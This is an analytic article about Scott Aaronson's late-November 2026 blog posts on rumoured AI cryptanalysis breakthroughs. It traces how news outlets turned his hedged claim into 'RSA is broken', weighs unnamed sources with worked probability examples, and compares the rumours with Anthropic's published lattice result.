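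Of Aaronson's posts, the one on 27 November came closest to discussing RSA. It begins with a caller asking whether the AI labs have broken RSA and are keeping it secret. Aaronson did not answer yes or no. He described a different result that he knew about, and treated everything else that might threaten current systems as rumour.

### The post of 27 November

Aaronson published *Every call* at about 2 p.m. on the Friday after Thanksgiving, 49 hours after his previous post. It is a comic dialogue in which Rich Midwit, an invented reporter for the equally fictional *Snake-in-the-Grass Financial Newsletter*, interrupts Aaronson's Thanksgiving dinner with a phone call. The title suggests that Aaronson had been getting many similar calls.

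In his first long answer, Aaronson said he had "specific information" that the labs would soon release "a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis". He added, in italics, that it "will not lead to imminent danger" for any system currently in use. He said he wished he could say more, "but I can't on the record". He distinguished this from the "endless rumors and speculations" he had heard about other results, some of which would put current systems at immediate risk if true.

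Aaronson meant this literally, even though the post is a comedy sketch. On 30 November he referred back to it as something he had "tried to explain to everyone last week", and repeated that the result he had known about was no imminent danger to current encryption.

Aaronson's new statement was narrower than his earlier one. Instead of "one or more bombshells", he now described a single breakthrough and some unconfirmed stories. He had earlier said that the labs were "sitting on" results, and now he said that one would be released soon. On 25 November it was unclear whether the danger was theoretical or practical, but he now said plainly that it was theoretical. He still did not name the company, the mathematical problem or his sources. He withdrew nothing from the earlier post. He also did not say outright that the coming breakthrough was one of the bombshells, although that is the obvious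 way to read the two posts together.

His knowledge had apparently improved in those two days. On 25 November he had said that he would be more confident about the details if he saw them or heard directly from someone at a lab. "Specific information" suggests that one of these had happened, or that somebody he trusted had told him much more than before. He did not say which. "On the record" means publishable under the speaker's name, so he seems to have known more than he felt free to publish. He did not say whether he had promised anyone to keep quiet. He had kept quiet on 25 November mostly because he was unsure about what he had heard, but now he was withholding information that he believed.

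The new claim was also easier to test. A company can keep results secret for years, so nobody could have disproved Aaronson's claim of 25 November. His claim of 27 November would have been proved wrong if no lab had published a major theoretical result in cryptanalysis within a few weeks, or if the result had turned out to endanger systems in use.

In the rest of the sketch, Rich distorts Aaronson's careful statements as soon as he repeats them. He asks whether the proof that "VP=VPN" leaves cryptography intact, confusing VNP with a VPN (virtual private network) and turning a proof that VP and VNP differ into a proof that they are equal. Aaronson explains that the VP ≠ VNP proof is a step toward proving P ≠ NP, which would for the first time make it possible to prove that modern codes are secure. Rich wrongly takes this to mean that a proof of P ≠ NP would show that RSA is secure.

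Aaronson starts to correct Rich by describing five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo set out in 1995. P ≠ NP holds both in Minicrypt and in Cryptomania, the world where public-key codes work, so proving it would not show which of the two we live in. Rich cuts him off because this is too complicated, and asks which cryptocurrencies to buy and which to sell.

Aaronson replies "Begone" and offers to send Rich 25 cents, since Rich must profit immediately from anything he learns. The joke comes from a story about Euclid, who supposedly told a servant to give a coin to a student who asked what he would gain from geometry. As on 25 November, Aaronson refuses to give people anything to trade on.

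### Why he did not dismiss the dangerous rumours

Aaronson said he had no "specific, actionable information" about dangerous breaks, but he gave two reasons for taking the rumours seriously.

His first reason was that many earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at the labs had turned out to be correct. He gave no examples or count. This record is some evidence, since it means accurate information was leaking from the companies, but it probably looks better than it is. When a rumour is true, the company eventually publishes a proof and people remember who heard about it first, whereas false rumours tend to fade without anyone announcing that they were false. The encryption rumours also weren't all equally believable, and the one about a proof of P = NP went against what Aaronson believed.

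The earlier rumours were also about theorems that the companies wanted to announce. A company with a working attack on encryption would have good reasons to keep it private while others replaced the systems at risk. A rumour about a dangerous break might therefore not be settled by publication for a long time, whether or not it was true.

The second reason was "priors", meaning how likely something is before any specific evidence comes in. Aaronson thought it would be "astonishing good luck" if every current system survived the new AI mathematicians "without a scratch". To take an invented example, if ten unrelated systems each had a 90% chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survived would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. At least one would probably be damaged, even though each looked fairly safe.

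Real systems are less independent than that. A fast factoring method would damage every system that relies on factoring, and if factoring is truly hard, they are all safe from that kind of attack. Counting each system separately therefore exaggerates the number of chances for something to go wrong. The argument still has some weight, because factoring, elliptic curves and structured lattices are different problems and AI could make progress on any of them.

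However, the argument does not establish when the damage will happen or how bad it will be. A scratch could be a theoretical result that nobody can use, and Aaronson had just said he knew of one on its way. That result alone would fulfil his expectation that some system would suffer. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect trouble of some kind eventually, but a much weaker reason to think a company already had a second, dangerous break in November 2026.

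Neither reason depended on his sources. He was in much the same position on the dangerous rumours as any other well-informed outsider, except that more people were telling him things. He said he was trying to be "both truthful *and* responsible", and was starting to explain why this was hard when Rich interrupted him.

| Proposition | Date | His stated confidence | His stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
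| The AI labs hold at least one unpublished breakthrough in code-breaking | 25 November | "virtually certain" | "multiple reliable sources", unnamed |
| The breakthrough is a particular result | 25 November | "much, much less confident" | Accounts that he feared others had garbled |
| Some future algorithms will break systems now in use | 25 November | Stated without a hedge | No source; he expected surprising algorithms along with the new lower bounds |
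| ECDSA is broken | 25 November | None; he sent readers elsewhere | None |
| The labs will soon release a major theoretical result that poses no imminent danger | 27 November | Stated as fact | "specific information", which he could not describe on the record |
| The labs also have a break that endangers systems now in use | 27 November | No figure; he took the rumours seriously | Rumours, the record of earlier rumours, and his priors |

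## How Cointelegraph, The Guardian and others reported the claim

Aaronson's post of 25 November named no source, company or mathematical problem, and reporters had no paper to consult. How well an outlet informed its readers depended mainly on how much of his wording it kept and whether it attributed one of the older rumours to him.

Cointelegraph, a news site for cryptocurrency investors, covered the post on 26 November. Its article quotes the blog and shows no sign of an interview. It included Aaronson's doubt about what the results were and his refusal to discuss ECDSA, the signature system that protects bitcoin. These were the most useful parts of the post for bitcoin owners, because they showed that Aaronson had said nothing about whether their coins were safe.

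### Nature and an early fact-check

*Nature* published a news report the same day. America 2.0's draft tracker of the rumours, *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), lists the headline as "Has AI just cracked Internet encryption? Rumoured 'bombshell' stuns scientists" and the time as 7 a.m. Eastern, 17 hours after Aaronson's post.

The word "rumoured" in that headline understates Aaronson's confidence, since he was "virtually certain" that a bombshell existed. But the headline also raises a break in the encryption that protects the internet, which he had not mentioned and which is far more specific and alarming than a result of unknown content. *Nature* put this part as a question, which is fair for an unconfirmed story, but many people see only the headline and remember its subject better than the fact that it was a question.

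The report seems to have been broader than the factoring rumour. In the Futurism article *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, Tangermann (2026) credits *Nature*'s reporter Davide Castelvecchi with explaining the fear that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic had an algorithm that solves the problems behind public-key codes far more efficiently. This would cover lattices and elliptic curves as well as RSA. Neither *Nature* nor Cointelegraph could have included Aaronson's statement that the coming result was no imminent danger, because he published it only on the afternoon of 27 November.

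The America 2.0 tracker, which opened on 28 November, included Aaronson's claim. It has four ratings for the claim that someone has broken RSA, and it gave the lowest, "low", which means rumour only. "Mixed" requires a published method or a statement from a lab, "credible" requires a method that outside cryptographers have checked or a repeatable demonstration on a non-trivial key, and "confirmed" requires the repeatable breaking of real-size keys. The low rating was correct by the tracker's criteria, but the scale measures published evidence, not probability, so the rating would still be low if a company had a working attack and told nobody.

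Even this careful page ties Aaronson too closely to RSA. It describes him as the best-known person to repeat the rumour and as trusting what he had heard, although he had vouched only that *some* result existed.

### The Guardian and the figure of "a few months"

*The Guardian* covered the story on Saturday 28 November, and two later articles describe what Aaronson told the paper. One is 新华网's *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), a *Science and Technology Daily* article that China's state news agency carried on 2 December. It reports that Aaronson told *The Guardian* of well-founded rumours that powerful AI models had made progress on mathematical problems that underlie encryption and had troubled researchers for decades. (This wording is translated back from Chinese, so it is not a quotation.) The article attributes to *The Guardian*, not Aaronson, the view that hackers might soon find it easier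 to read bank transactions, diplomatic cables and private emails.

*AI Labs Are Sitting on Encryption 'Bombshells,' Top Scientist Warns* (Faisal, 2026), published by the Pakistani site Paktechstan, also reports Aaronson saying that a result affecting the security of banks and governments could surface "in as soon as a few months". Aaronson gave no such timeframe in his post of 25 November, so the remark may come from an interview, but Faisal is a weak source for its exact wording and context.

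If the quotation is accurate, it could refer to the unpublished results that Aaronson believed the labs already held, or to his separate forecast that AI would eventually find algorithms that break systems in use. "A few months" sounds more like the forecast, because on 27 November he said that the labs would release the result he knew about "soon" and that it endangered nothing deployed. A forecast about the coming months rests on his judgement of how fast AI is improving, not on information from a source inside a company.

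Faisal's article loses this distinction. The summary at the top of the page describes the bombshells themselves as surfacing within months, and the headline ends "Banks May Have Months, Not Years". "In as soon as a few months" is an estimate of the earliest date at which something might become public, but the headline turns it into an estimate of how long banks have left. A theoretical result could appear in three months and still leave every bank's encryption usable for years. The body of the article is more careful, and describes the claim as a rumour that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had confirmed.

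Faisal also paired Aaronson's claim with a warning from the Bank of England. In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November, the Bank said that advances in AI and quantum computing could put at risk the cryptography protecting critical financial systems. The report is very unlikely to have been a response to Aaronson's blog post, which had appeared only the previous afternoon. It gave banks a separate reason to prepare, and a better one because it did not depend on anonymous sources. But a reader who saw the two together could easily think the Bank had confirmed what Aaronson had heard.

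### Axios and P = NP

The Bank's warning also appears in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), an Axios article from the morning of 28 November. The article is mainly about the possibility that AI would prove P = NP. It quotes Aaronson as "virtually certain", on the basis of multiple reliable sources, that the labs were sitting on "bombshells", but leaves out his next sentence, in which he said he was much less confident about what the bombshells were. It also leaves out his statement of the previous afternoon, which had been public for more than 17 hours. The America 2.0 tracker quoted that statement in an update less than two hours after the Axios article appeared.

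Straight after the quotation, Basu and Sabin wrote that an encryption breakthrough could be so destabilising that the companies or the US government might consider it too dangerous to publish. Their headline also ended with "too dangerous to publish". This was their own speculation, as Aaronson had given no reason for the delay in publication.

The focus on P = NP also made the stakes look larger, since P = NP would threaten far more than RSA. A fast factoring algorithm would not prove P = NP, because nobody knows how to rewrite every other problem with easily checked answers as a factoring problem. A lattice algorithm of the kind Anthropic was about to publish would not prove it either. Aaronson considered P = NP very unlikely. Axios ended the article with his remark that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far", which is the opposite of the outcome Axios warned about in most of the article.

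The article was more careful elsewhere. Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer who founded the company KeyCryptic, told Axios that if P = NP were true, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory but "not necessarily broken in practice". Basu and Sabin pointed out that AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption, and that shortcuts for particular codes might exist even if P ≠ NP. Experts also told them that many organisations do not know which cryptographic algorithms they use, and that upgrading can mean physically replacing equipment. These problems would make any real break more damaging.

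### The companies' silence

In the early afternoon of 30 November, five days after Aaronson's post, Newsroom America was still reporting that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had commented. 新华网 cited the companies' continued silence, repeated statements from experts and the sudden appearance of a "mysterious" group of cryptographers as reasons the rumours looked well founded.

Silence was weak evidence of a dangerous secret. Companies often decline to discuss unpublished work, and Anthropic had an ordinary reason to, because it was preparing to announce a lattice result that it had already shared with the US government and some cryptographers. It could not have truthfully denied having a breakthrough in cryptanalysis. If it had denied only that it had broken RSA, reporters would have asked about lattices and elliptic curves next, and refusing to answer either question would have revealed the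 subject.

As a result, the most alarming version of the story went unanswered for five days. On 30 November, Aaronson complained that he did not understand why Anthropic had not simply released the paper once the rumours began, since the result posed no imminent threat.

In the meantime, people who knew something dropped hints that pointed away from RSA. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported for The Record that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had posted about seeing a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA. Andrew Curran, the AI commentator who had described the earlier rumours, noticed a change to the online agenda of a closed cryptography meeting held at MIT on 17 November. According to 新华网, organisers had replaced the title of a session on interpreting Anthropic's results with the word "discussion". Curran correctly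 guessed that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in *theoretical* cryptanalysis.

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, confirmed nothing but told his followers that some of the speculation was exaggerated and some of it completely wrong. He belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which became public on 29 November. Stephen Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had factored the 896-bit number, shared a link to a CIRG statement, from 21 leading cryptographers, that "has not been published yet". The link was good evidence that an announcement was coming, but it did not indicate the subject, so people who already believed that someone had broken RSA could read it as support.

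### Elon Musk and the German cybersecurity agency

By that weekend the most widespread story was that an AI lab had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys, the size that many systems use. Elon Musk responded to it on X by saying that he had heard this "from a few people". (Tangermann places the remark on the weekend of 28 and 29 November and 新华网 on 30 November, probably because it was already Monday in Beijing.)

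Musk did not say who these people were or how they knew. The rumour had been public for more than a week, so they could have read it on X. His remark would have been useful evidence only if at least one of them had information from inside a lab, which he did not claim. But it brought the story to a very large audience, with the apparent support of someone who might have good contacts in the industry.

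On the morning of Monday, 30 November, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security announced that its experts were examining the claim about 2,048-bit RSA. Tangermann took this from a Reuters report and quoted the agency as "intensively reviewing" the claim. But Futurism wrote in its headline that the agency "Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked". A national cybersecurity agency would examine such a claim, true or false, once enough people were asking about it. The rumour had prompted the announcement, which the headline presented as new evidence for the rumour.

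Tangermann added that earlier in the month the agency had raised its assessment of the threat to IT systems to "tense to critical". Reuters had reported that change on 19 November, six days before Aaronson's post, and Tangermann did not connect the change to RSA.

A detail in the same Futurism article points the other way. Anonymous sources had told Reuters that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of *post-quantum* encryption, which is meant to replace systems such as RSA. If the sources were right, the announcement would be about a different family of encryption systems from RSA. Tangermann wrote that it was unclear whether the discovery had anything to do with the rumours, which was a fair summary of what outsiders knew that day.

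The *New York Post* put the story on at least its online front page the same morning. Judging by the link, the story was that AI could soon break the encryption protecting much of the internet, and that some people feared this was already happening. A reader of Aaronson's blog who posted the link told him the newspaper had "somewhat misquoted" him, but didn't say which words were wrong.

### MIT Technology Review on the origin of the rumour

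*MIT Technology Review* published an explainer shortly before Anthropic's announcement. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised the explainer on the morning of 30 November. The magazine stressed the lack of evidence and considered it too early to assess the threat. It also pointed out that Shor's algorithm needs a quantum computer that nobody has built. Readers needed this detail because the rumour was about ordinary computers.

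The magazine thought recent AI results gave the rumours some credibility, and mentioned three: the Riemann proof, the factoring of a 270-digit number with Claude's help, and the two weaknesses Google DeepMind found in 1,024-bit RSA. These results are evidence that AI systems had become good at mathematics and useful to code-breakers, but much weaker evidence of a fast factoring algorithm, since none came close to one.

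In Alex Thorn's chronology, the factoring claim appeared four days before Aaronson's post. The summary reverses this order, describing speculation that began with the post and soon "coalesced" into a rumour about factoring. Aaronson gave a respected name to a story that already existed. The order affects how to judge the evidence, because a rumour that grew out of his post would add no evidence beyond the post itself, while an earlier one might in principle have had its own source. Since the rumour came first, Aaronson could also have heard the same anonymous story as his readers.

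The summary also describes Aaronson as "virtually certain" about "the AI labs Anthropic and OpenAI", although he named no company in that sentence. Within two hours, Newsroom America published a second article with much of the same wording. Anyone searching for confirmation that day could have found both and mistaken them for independent reports, although most of their facts came from one report.

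### From "one or more bombshells" to "RSA is broken"

Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources", that the AI labs were "now sitting on one or more bombshells in that area". A few small changes turned this into the statement that RSA is broken. No single outlet made all of these changes, and the writers did not necessarily copy from each other.

Axios made the simplest change by cutting the sentence that followed, where Aaronson admitted that he was much less sure what the bombshells were. Every word it quoted was accurate, but readers no longer knew that he was certain only that a result existed. They could assume he was just as certain about whatever they imagined the result to be.

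The next change was to join the claim to the forecast just before it, that some future algorithms "will break currently deployed cryptosystems". To a reader who assumes the bombshells are those algorithms, the "multiple reliable sources" seem to confirm that a break already exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quoted the two phrases side by side and wrote that one could see why they had caused some panic.

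About seven hours after the post, BigGo Finance began an article by reporting that Aaronson, "citing multiple sources", had said OpenAI or Anthropic may have found a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time on ordinary computers. The article kept the word "may", but it made his sources appear to support a specific breakthrough that he had not been able to confirm. He had cited them only for the existence of some unnamed breakthrough.

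News reports then changed "polynomial time" to "practical", although a polynomial method can be too slow to use and the rumours didn't specify the exponent. Suppose a factoring method takes n^11 steps, where n is the number of bits in the key. Since 2,048 is 2^11, a 2,048-bit key would need 2^121 steps, compared with about 2^117 for the best published method. A lab could therefore have a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, which would be a major discovery in computer science, and still break today's keys more slowly than existing software.

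Finally, the hedges disappeared. "May have found a way to factor" became a claim that a lab had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. Musk had heard this claim from a few people, and the German agency was examining it. On social media, people stated as fact that someone had broken RSA. Martin, writing after Anthropic's papers came out, called these claims false.

Readers should have been less confident that a lab could break RSA than that the labs had some code-breaking breakthrough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader was 97% sure of a breakthrough, saw a 30% chance that any such breakthrough was a polynomial-time factoring method, and saw a 50% chance that such a method would work fast enough on real keys. The chance that a lab could break RSA this way would be 0.97 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 15%. Someone who had seen only the shortened quotation and the headline about RSA might have put it at 97%.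 The second and third figures could reasonably be much lower, and Aaronson's post contained nothing to help readers choose them.

His statement of 27 November should have stopped this, since it separated the result he knew about from the stories he had only heard. 新华网 later quoted it almost in full and kept the two apart, but where Aaronson had referred to "how many previous rumors" about the labs' mathematics had turned out to be correct, the Chinese version said that *most* had. Aaronson had not said how many were wrong, so the correct rumours could have been a minority.

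Mowshowitz concluded on 5 December that much of the early talk looked like a misinterpretation of Aaronson. Such a misinterpretation explains much of what happened after 25 November, including how Aaronson's name became linked to the factoring story, but not the anonymous claims that were already circulating when he wrote his post.

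## What unnamed sources could show, and the dispute over speaking out

On Sunday 29 November, the day before Anthropic published its result, readers had no paper they could use to check Aaronson's claim, which rested on unnamed sources. Its credibility depended on whether those sources were honest and in a position to know, whether each had learned of the result independently, and whether their information had reached Aaronson accurately.

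### Honesty and access

The sources' honesty was the easiest of these to accept. Aaronson called them reliable, and because he knew who they were, he could allow for anyone who tended to exaggerate. His own reputation could also have suffered if they had made the story up.

The sources' access to information is harder to judge. An honest person who has only heard a rumour may repeat it whether or not it is true, so their repeating it adds almost no evidence. On 25 November Aaronson was still waiting to hear directly from someone at a lab, so his sources were probably outsiders. They could have been cryptographers whom a company had consulted, friends of employees, or professors who had read public posts on X. Journalists who rely on unnamed sources usually give readers some idea of how those sources know. Axios, for instance, attributed its report on unreleased models to more than 20 people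 familiar with internal discussions. Aaronson said only that he had multiple reliable sources.

Aaronson's post of 27 November was better evidence of access, although he described his sources even less. He now knew that a result would come out soon and that it would not endanger systems in use. To know both, someone had to be aware of a company's plans and understand the mathematics well enough to judge the danger.

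A truthful, well-placed source can also have an interest in spreading the story. Ben Recht, who had called for calm about quantum computers, accused Anthropic on 1 December of running "a scare campaign" around its results. If he was right, people at the company would have been glad that Aaronson passed the story on. But Recht gave no evidence that anyone had planned a campaign. A few lines earlier he had written that the company had not worked out how to assemble a competent communications team, which doesn't fit well with a deliberate one.

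### Two sources or one

In an example with invented numbers, a reader at first thinks there is a 30% chance that some AI lab has an unpublished breakthrough in cryptanalysis. Two people then say that a lab has one. Each would say this 50% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so each is five times as likely to say it if it is true.

A 30% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 7. The first source's account multiplies those odds by five, to 15 to 7, which is 15 chances in 22, or about 68%. If the second source learned of the result separately, the second account multiplies the odds by five again, to 75 to 7, or about 91%. But if both sources are repeating one briefing, the second would have told the same story whether the briefing was right or wrong, so the reader should stay at 68%, even if ten more people from that briefing repeat it.

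Readers usually can't tell whether two sources were briefed together or learned the story separately. Suppose the two cases seem equally likely at first. The probability that the story is true is then about 75%, somewhat lower than 80%, the midpoint between the figures for the two cases. Two people with separate information would both tell a false story only one time in 100, but a single false briefing would mislead both one time in ten. So if the story is false, the two most likely got it from the same place.

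| Sources (all figures invented) | Chance that a result exists |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One, or any number repeating one briefing | 68% |
| Two, with separate and shared origins equally likely | 75% |
| Two independent | 91% |
| Three independent | 98% |
| Four independent | 99.6% |

On these numbers, Aaronson would have needed three or four independent sources, or one much better source, to be "virtually certain". A description from someone who said they had read the paper might be a hundred times likelier if the paper existed than if it didn't, and would alone raise the reader's probability from 30% to about 98%.

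The result also depends on the starting probability. Anthropic had published an attack on a post-quantum signature system in July, and AI had been settling famous problems all autumn, so a reader could reasonably have started at 60%. One briefing would raise that to 88%, and two independent sources would raise it to 97%. Whether the sources are independent matters less when the claim is more plausible to begin with.

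There were soon signs that Aaronson's sources might have got their information from the same place. On 30 November Aaronson referred to "the many cryptographers briefed" on Anthropic's result. The next day Recht wrote that Anthropic employees had presented it on 16 November at a conference at MIT, to cryptographers and people from the cryptocurrency business. (An account of the conference agenda puts the meeting on the 17th.) Aaronson never said that his sources were in that audience. If they were, they were well placed to know about the result, but they had all learned of it from one company.

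That would still have been good evidence. Two people who attended the same talk could each confirm that it took place and roughly what the speakers claimed. But their accounts wouldn't be two independent checks on the proof, because both might easily have missed the same mistake. An audience of cryptographers is at least more likely than most to catch one.

The meeting cannot explain the ECDSA rumour of 15 November, though, because that rumour came before either date given for the talk. The RingLWE rumour came a few days after it.

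To readers who followed the story in the press, each new report also looked like another source. In the invented example, suppose a reader who puts the probability at 68% counts Aaronson's post, Musk's remark and two newspaper articles as four more independent sources. Each one multiplies the odds by five, so the reader ends above 99.9%, even if all four go back to the same briefing.

### From some result to a particular one

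People can pass on the news that a result exists much more accurately than they can pass on its content. "They have something big in cryptography" has few details to get wrong, but leaving one word out of a statement about an algorithm can change what it means for security.

Aaronson was better at catching errors than most people in the chain. If someone had told him that the proof of VP ≠ VNP broke RSA, he would have known that this was wrong. His expertise was less useful against a plausible mistake. A lab could quite conceivably have found a polynomial-time factoring method, so he couldn't tell from that claim alone whether it was accurate or a garbled report about some other problem.

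The invented example also shows how little a general claim supports a specific one. Suppose 2 points of the reader's original 30% were for factoring in P and 28 were for other breakthroughs. The two sources say only that a lab has some breakthrough, which makes each possibility more likely in the same proportion. When the total rises to 91%, factoring in P therefore rises from 2% to about 6%. Even if the reader became certain that a breakthrough existed, factoring in P would reach only about 7% (2/30).

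A source who names factoring provides evidence that the breakthrough is in factoring. But factoring is the best-known problem in the field, and a muddled story about another result could easily turn into a story about factoring. If a story is four times as likely to mention factoring when factoring really is the result, the odds of factoring rise from 2:28 to 8:28, or about 22%, for a reader already certain that a lab has some breakthrough.

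Someone who initially thought a factoring breakthrough more likely would also end up with a higher estimate. Recht criticised the rumours, but he had posted over the weekend about why he wouldn't be surprised if RSA had been broken. *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* (Recht, 2026) calls factoring one of the most perplexing puzzles in complexity theory. One reason is that a yes-or-no question about factors has an easily checked proof whether the answer is yes or no. For example, the factorisation 7 × 13 proves that 91 has a prime factor below 10 and that it has none below 5. Theorists don't expect the hardest problems with easily checked answers to have this property, so an efficient factoring method would upset much less of complexity theory than a proof of P = NP.

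Even "a lab can break RSA" could mean several things, some of which involve no new mathematics. America 2.0 gives two past examples. In 2012 researchers recovered the private keys of tens of thousands of network devices that had generated them with too little randomness. In 2017 a flaw in Infineon's security chips made some 2,048-bit keys practical to factor. An AI system that found another flaw of this kind would endanger users immediately, although factoring in general would be as hard as before.

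### The sceptics' case

Alex Thorn of the cryptocurrency firm Galaxy, who had traced the order of the rumours, pointed out that no one had produced a paper, a named source, a broken key or a factored challenge number to support them. *Nature* wrote on 26 November that it could not confirm the rumours, as America 2.0 noted, and *The Guardian* reported two days later that the AI companies had made no concrete announcements about encryption.

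The strongest evidence against the factoring rumour was that nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number that is the largest in the old public challenge. Anyone with a fast enough method could have posted a factor anonymously, and others could have checked it with a single division without learning how the method worked. So the people spreading the rumour on X almost certainly either did not have such a method or did not want to prove that they did. They could still have heard about one, and a company that wanted to keep the discovery secret would not have posted a factor either.

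Thorn's objections were strong against the claim that a lab had broken RSA, but they counted for little against Aaronson's own claim that some lab had an important unpublished result. Aaronson had said on 27 November that the result he knew about was theoretical, and a theoretical break doesn't produce a stolen key or a factored number. The lack of a paper would also be expected if a company was about to publish.

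Charles Guillemet, Ledger's chief technology officer, was also sceptical and, according to The Defiant, doubted "a complete cryptographic break". Aaronson had not claimed one, so both could be right. Ledger sells devices that store private keys, so it has an interest in keeping its customers calm, but its chief technology officer also has to take real attacks seriously. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says He's Heard Rumours That an AI Lab Has Cracked* (2026) cited cryptographers as making a similar point on 30 November, that nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical break of 2,048-bit RSA.

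A careful reader on 29 November could therefore have been fairly confident that an important theoretical result was coming, and considered a working attack on RSA possible but unsupported.

### The charge of irresponsibility

Other critics objected to Aaronson's having said anything at all. The *Financial Times* called his 25 November post "a very annoying blog post". Aaronson seems at first to have written that the newspaper had called *him* very annoying, but a reader replied with the original line, and his text now has the correct version. The post revealed that a secret existed and then told readers to look elsewhere for the details, which would understandably annoy a journalist.

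Recht's objection was more serious. On 30 November he blamed "irresponsible rumor-mongering by another blogger" for the talk that someone had broken RSA. He also apologised for his own part in it. His weekend post had been a joke, but people took it seriously, and many replied by asking Musk's chatbot Grok for reassurance. The next day he wrote that Aaronson's sentence about bombshells had "started a whisper campaign".

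The factoring rumour was four days older than Aaronson's post, but it is fair to say that he made the rumours far more credible. Before 25 November, newspapers that wanted to report them had only anonymous accounts and secondhand remarks to quote. Afterwards they could quote a prize-winning computer scientist who was "virtually certain" of something, and several did.

By Aaronson's count, hundreds of people on social media called him an irresponsible rumour-monger or worse. One demanded that his university fire him, on the mistaken grounds that only a quantum computer could ever threaten encryption. Aaronson found that this critic was an investor in D-Wave, which makes quantum computers. Another critic, whose account was full of antisemitic posts, asked Grok whether Aaronson was Jewish.

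The more reasonable critics were worried about panic. *Breaking crypto* (Grossman, 2026) describes the underlying fear that everything people have ever encrypted will suddenly become readable. Some people were certainly frightened that weekend, but it is less clear that they did anything harmful as a result. Bitcoin fell by more than 13% after the US National Security Agency issued a warning on 2 December, a week after Aaronson's post, and Grossman attributes the fall to the warning. A week of rumours may have made investors more nervous, but the fall is poor evidence that Aaronson's post caused a panic in the market.

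The warning also gave people nothing to act on, because Aaronson had not said whether the problem was with RSA or with lattices. A company worried about RSA would want to move to the new lattice-based codes quickly, but if the problem was with lattices, it might want to wait. An organisation that delayed its move because of vague talk about broken encryption would have stayed longer on codes that a quantum computer can break with far less effort. The cryptographers of CIRG stressed this risk once Anthropic's papers were out.

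### Aaronson's reply

Aaronson answered his critics on 30 November, when it was clear that Anthropic was about to publish. He wrote that his "crime" was refusing to lie when commenters on his blog asked him directly. He said he had answered questions as openly and honestly as he could, as he always had, however much people mocked him for it.

Aaronson compared the situation to hearing meowing from a bag and being almost certain that there was a cat inside. He had also heard that the bag contained "venomous snakes and live Ebola", and he could neither dismiss those stories nor say how much to believe them. He said he could not trace the "chain of custody" of these dangerous rumours, meaning that he did not know who had passed them to whom. He invited his critics to apologise, though he did not expect them to.

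Aaronson's comparison is a fair summary of what he wrote on 27 November. It fits his 25 November post less well, because there he mentioned the bombshells just after forecasting broken systems and did not say that he had no reliable information about a practical attack.

The defence about lying is also incomplete, because Aaronson could have left the questions unpublished, and the claim that spread around the world was in a post of his own. The constant questions explain why he wanted to address the subject, but they did not force him to answer.

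Declining to comment would have given readers a strong hint, however, because Aaronson had answered nearly every question for 21 years. Refusing to comment protects a secret only if the person also refuses when there is nothing to hide, and he would have had to start doing so long before.

Anthropic's announcement confirmed that Aaronson had been telling the truth about an undisclosed breakthrough, but it does not show that he was right to mention it when he did. A guess could also have turned out to be correct, and critics mostly objected to the effect of his claim on people who could not check it.

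Silence would also have had drawbacks. By 24 November anonymous accounts were already claiming a proof of P = NP, and Aaronson could not have stopped them or kept Musk from repeating what he had heard. Without Aaronson's post of 27 November, no named expert with inside information would have told the public before that weekend that the coming result was not an imminent danger. His statement was correct and publicly available, though several news organisations ignored it.

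The second post is therefore easier to defend than the first. It gave readers true and reassuring information that they could not easily get elsewhere, while the first mostly revealed that there was a secret. Aaronson apparently did not yet have the second post's specific information when he wrote the first, two days earlier, but he could have left out the word "bombshells" or added that he knew of no attack that anyone could carry out.

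### What cryptographers advise

In the spring, Aaronson had wondered whether quantum computing would soon reach a point at which researchers should stop publishing. He reported at the time that the cryptographers and security experts he most respected strongly disagreed. They told him that their field had decades of experience with the question and that "the answer is that you publish". If that terrified people who were still using vulnerable systems, they said, perhaps those people needed to be terrified.

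This advice is about results. Unlike a rumour, a published paper that frightens people also shows them which systems are affected and lets other experts check it. Aaronson could not have followed the advice, because he had no paper to publish. Anthropic had one, and both he and Recht thought the company should have released its work sooner. Recht held that if Anthropic had simply posted the paper online, "nothing would have happened". That may be too optimistic, because many newspapers would have covered any AI attack on encryption, but reporters would at least have had a text to show to other cryptographers.

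Charles Hoskinson, who works in cryptocurrency and was one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a *hash* of the paper's title on X before the title was public. A hash is a short string of characters that anyone can compute from a text but that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. Once the title was public, people could compute its hash, compare it with the one Hoskinson had posted, and see that he had known the title in advance. Aaronson could have posted a hash of a summary of what his sources had told him, which would have let readers check later how accurate the sources had been.

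Aaronson wrote that Michael DeBono soon discovered the title by using two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to generate plausible titles and computing the hash of each until one matched. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long string of random characters to the title before hashing it.

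## Anthropic's lattice result compared with the claim

Late on 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, including the theoretical result Aaronson had described three days earlier. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for attacking the kind of structured lattice used in the new post-quantum standards. The algorithm does not apply to RSA or ECDSA, the subjects of the most widespread rumours, and nobody could run it against a real key.

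### The review group and the guessed title

On 29 November, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Otto (2026) reported the launch in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* and noted that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break.

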